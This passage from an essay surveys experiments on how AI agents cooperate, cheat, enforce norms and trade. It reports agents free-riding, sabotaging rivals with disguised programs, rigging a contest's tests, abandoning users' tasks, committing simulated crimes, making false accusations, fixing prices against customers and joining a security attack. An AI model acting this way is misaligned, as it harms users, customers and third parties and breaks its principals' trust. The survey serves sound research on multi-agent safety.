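Agents are much less consistent. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports a 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which agents could join an institution that punished free-riders. Ordinary language models contributed 69 to 94 percent of what they could. OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which reason at length before answering, contributed 27 to 63 percent and explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), contributions fell slightly when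 agents had the option to punish, whatever the size of the model. Agents that contributed more also attracted more punishment, although a norm against cheating depends on punishing those who contribute less.

Punishment can protect cheats. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation in which agents came to punish those that failed to punish cheats, a second layer of enforcement like the one in Milgrom and colleagues' model. But when the researchers told agents to be very bold and vengeful, almost all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and agents that punished cheating were punished for it.

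Newer models aren't reliably better at sharing limited resources. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which agents had to share a resource such as a fishery. The resource or the group collapsed in 43 of 45 combinations of model and setting. In 2026, Anthropic asked agents to share a computer system with limited capacity, and the agents flooded it with requests. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million jobs, of which the system accepted 117.

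In an Anthropic experiment, a newer model settled open conflicts by truce more often than older ones did. Anthropic put three agents on the same server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. They soon locked one another out and planted disguised programs that shut down rivals' work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or never ended in most of the 120 runs per model. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first won by force.

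In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up. This comes close to an institution, because the agents agreed on a procedure and accepted the result, but the procedure lasted for only one dispute. In one run, the winner had chosen tests likely to favour its own language, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for.

### Loans and promises in a small world

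In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) studied what agents would do in an economy if nobody told them how to behave. They ran 24 small worlds for 25 days each, with six identical agents per world running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 units a day, plus a small amount whenever it used the model. In most of the worlds, an agent that reached zero was permanently removed. Agents could earn energy by solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. An agent that solved none would last less than 13 days without help.

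The agents could send messages, vote for a leader and give energy to one another, but they had no instructions about lending or keeping promises. In half the worlds in the main comparison, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, the leader had only a title and the system assigned puzzles at random.

In an earlier trial world with no paid work, agents exchanged 83 messages and never gave each other anything. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, they made 86 transfers. Of these, 34 went to agents that couldn't have paid the next daily charge, and 30 of the recipients were still running after that charge. There was only one such trial world, so its lack of transfers might be due to chance.

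Zhang and Shang counted 20 loans across all 24 worlds. They included only loans followed by a return payment within a day, so the count doesn't show how often borrowers failed to repay. Candidates also made 54 promises to give another agent a puzzle if they won. The candidates kept 15 and clearly broke two. The other 37 didn't meet the test for either, for example because the candidate lost. One leader who broke a promise later told the victim, "You were the one I cut." In 18 cases, an agent admitted a failure and stayed out of the next election.

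The agents responded most to what the rules actually did. Deleting the instruction to survive made little difference. But when energy no longer affected whether agents could continue, transfers fell from 41 to 1 in the matched comparison, while agents kept competing for puzzles. Leaders who controlled the puzzles made the worlds more unequal, but they also reduced the number of days when puzzles went unassigned.

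This is good evidence that agents can invent loans and political bargains within days. But they relied on software that Zhang and Shang had built, which kept the accounts, checked the solutions, counted the votes and stopped agents from spending energy they didn't have. None of the eight kinds of event that Zhang and Shang counted was a shared record of broken promises or a penalty imposed by other agents. The agents' arrangements depended on designed ones, much as North would expect.

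### When researchers supply the police

Since agents haven't built lasting institutions with records and sanctions, researchers have built some for them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues started from Emergence World, a simulated town created by the company Emergence AI. The town had a constitution and a police station, but reporting a crime had no effect. Emergence AI ran five worlds, one for each of four models and one with a mix of models. Outcomes ranged from stable government by discussion to the death of every agent, and the world running on Grok was the most violent.

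Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town on a smaller scale with ten Grok agents, which could punch, threaten, rob and commit arson. The table gives total crimes over five runs of three simulated days each.

| Rules in the town | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than "Anchor" |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Sanctions, with reports proven only some of the time | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, with a signed record that proves every valid report | 260 | 9 |
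| Software refuses every crime | 0 | 0 |

Anchor, an agent whose instructions seem to have inclined it towards crime, committed most of the offences, and sanctions did not stop it. In a later set of runs, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them. Agents other than Anchor committed fewer crimes when there were sanctions, and fewest when proof was certain, though five runs are too few to be sure why.

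*In Search of Machine Normativity* suggests that sanctions can fail because an agent's instructions and training determine what it treats as at stake. Researchers therefore can't predict its behaviour from the payoffs alone. A fine deters a merchant because he wants the money, but it may not deter an agent instructed to intimidate people. Two of the three researchers designed the record system they were testing. They chose Grok because it had behaved worst, so their results may make sanctions look weaker than they would be with other models.

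In their last and more troubling study, they divided the agents among three organisations and let one run the town's central computer dishonestly. That organisation let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. The other agents kept filing complaints, but none proposed removing the dishonest organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it. Medieval merchants could take their business to another fair when a ruler mistreated them. These agents had a reason and a way to change a bad institution, but didn't try. The runs lasted only a few simulated days, so the agents might have tried eventually.

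In other experiments, too, institutions that made cheating pointless worked better than those that punished it afterwards. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a comparison in which contracts and mediators produced far more cooperation than repeated play or reputation. They also cite a market of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than sanctions or a court.

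### Agents that trade real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained on a company message board without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for things such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Afterwards, the employees met to exchange the goods.

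The agents bargained well enough, but the experiment didn't test whether they could hold each other to their deals. The traders were colleagues, so anyone who sold a snowboard and then kept it would have had to face the buyer at work. The company had also promised that the exchanges would take place.

The experiment also casts doubt on selection by owners, who won't reliably keep the better agent if they can't tell which one served them better. Anthropic secretly ran extra versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker one did and, as a buyer, paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. But people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 participants who had the weaker model in one of these markets and the stronger one in the other, 11 preferred the goods and prices that the weaker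 one got them.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) ran a similar experiment with books in six offices, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their owners ranked lower so that everybody would get one. This apparent norm of fairness more likely came from the agents' training than from the market, since they were all Claude models.

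### Remembering rules or evolving them

The same doubt applies to nearly all of these experiments, because language models are trained on a great deal of writing about human societies, including the research that the experiments imitate. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the instructions from the letter game and asked what they recognised. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match was to repeat the same choice. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one choice. The agents may therefore have been reproducing a result from their training data.

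Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the original experiments, argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models had misunderstood the situation. Every model they asked answered that it was playing against one opponent, not a group. If each pair had stuck with its first match, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. Remembering the textbook answer also doesn't explain why a few stubborn agents could overturn an agreement, or why Llama 3.1 groups sometimes switched from one letter to another on their own.

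The reply is convincing about the group's behaviour, which no agent could have planned. But that behaviour depended heavily on the agents' habit of repeating what worked, which may well have come from training. Barrie and Törnberg think a completely new game would be a better test, though they admit that such a game is hard to invent.

For a marketplace, it may not matter where a useful rule came from. Agents that remember how escrow works don't have to spend a century discovering it. But they may remember only part of how an institution works. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that a search program evolved for a public goods game with rules that agents wrote after discussion. One evolved rule required players to spend a token of their own on punishing anyone who had contributed less than ten. In ten runs with discussion, none of the agents' sets of rules had players punish each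 other. Nine included administrative penalties, apparently copied from the wording of human institutions, but the simulation had no administrator to impose them.

Anthropic similarly concludes that its models learned about courts and reputations in training, but don't necessarily have the habits that people acquired by living with both.

Agents could also use arrangements that people never had. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even if they meet only once. For example, a program could deal honestly with any partner whose code is identical to its own and cheat everyone else. If its owner changes the code to cheat, the two programs no longer match and the partner cheats too. This would remove the need for courts or records, but it doesn't suit today's agents, because companies keep their best models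 secret and nobody can reliably tell how a language model will behave by reading its internal numbers.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

The norms that agents develop most easily may be ones that nobody else wants. Suppose n shops each buy a product for $10, customers will pay up to $20, and one customer comes each round and buys from the cheapest shop. If all the shops charge $20, each earns 10/n dollars a round on average. A shop that undercuts the others by a cent earns almost $10 once. If the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for good, it earns nothing after that. Keeping prices high is worthwhile for each shop if

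(10/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two shops need a δ of at least 0.5, and eight need 0.875. This is the same condition as the earlier one for two traders to stay honest, with n in place of α. Software that changes prices every minute makes δ very close to 1, so the speed that helps agents keep their promises to each other also helps them overcharge customers.

In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight AI agents sold the same product, each with instructions to maximise its own profits. When they could send private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they watched a public price list and matched one another's prices to the penny.

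Pricing programs formed rules among themselves before language models did. Hadfield and Koh cite simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which programs that learned by trial and error kept prices above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while, and then prices gradually rose again. Without being instructed to, the programs had evolved a cartel, with a pricing norm and a way of punishing programs that broke it. This is probably the clearest case so far of agents developing their own enforcement.

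Real markets also provide evidence. German petrol stations began using pricing software widely in 2017, and a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. That pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station manage its costs.

Hadfield and Koh describe research suggesting that some prices may be high simply because learning programs stop testing low prices too soon, and that making the programs experiment more pushes prices down. Regulators could require simple pricing programs to experiment more, but this probably wouldn't work for language models that can already predict that a price war would hurt every seller.

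AI agents can collude on more than prices. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe a 2026 security incident in which OpenAI agents found each other through a shared store of software, and most of the agents active there joined an attack. The testers had deliberately relaxed some safeguards but hadn't arranged for the agents to meet.

Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes model an extreme version of the problem. In their model, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't reliably distinguish ordinary machines from ones that copy themselves faster, the fast copiers take over and people end up with nothing to consume. Real companies would switch off such machines long before then, but the model shows why the survival of an agent or a rule doesn't prove that people benefit from it.

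### Agents that learn a community's norms

In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Gillian Hadfield proposes building agents that can recognise and follow the norms of the community they work in. She calls this "normative competence" and defines it as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and act differently in future. Developers already train models on written principles, but a fixed list can't cover every community or keep up when norms change.

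The proposal builds on Hadfield's earlier work with Barry Weingast, who also helped to create the law merchant model. In their theory, a community needs members who are willing to punish wrongdoing even when they aren't the victims, and who agree on what counts as wrong. Small groups can reach that agreement by talking. Larger ones need what Hadfield and Weingast call a classification institution, such as a court or legislature, whose decisions establish which behaviour everyone should punish. People will keep following it only if its rulings are clear, stable and impartial. The essay proposes new institutions of this kind that agents can read and consult at the speed they work.

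This would address several of the failures described above. Anchor received sanctions but didn't change its behaviour, and agents in the public goods games punished the wrong players. An agent with normative competence would do better in both cases. With an official source of rulings, the agents in the dishonest town would also have known whom to believe, as long as the source was honest.

An agent that follows local norms will also follow bad ones. Among sellers that match each other's prices, a newcomer that cut its price would face a price war and could learn from this sanction to charge more. Hadfield's theory addresses this by ranking communities. A religious group, for example, may shun members who break its rules but must still obey the law against violence. In the same way, an agent would have to put competition law above the habits of other sellers. It would also need to know which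 agents belong to the community, since a cheat could create a hundred new agents to fake a norm.

Companies have begun to work on the content of such norms. According to the 凤凰网 report, which relays the *Financial Times*, Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers serve their clients while still reaching fair outcomes. It is studying how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent. These norms would be designed by one company for its own models, but other companies' agents would have to deal with them.

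A market with an unfamiliar rule would be a good test of normative competence. For instance, researchers could instruct the established agents to refuse to deal with anyone who names a price in the first message, and never to explain why. A newcomer couldn't find that rule in its training data, so it would have to learn it from the refusals. The researchers could then reverse the rule and see how long the newcomer took to notice.
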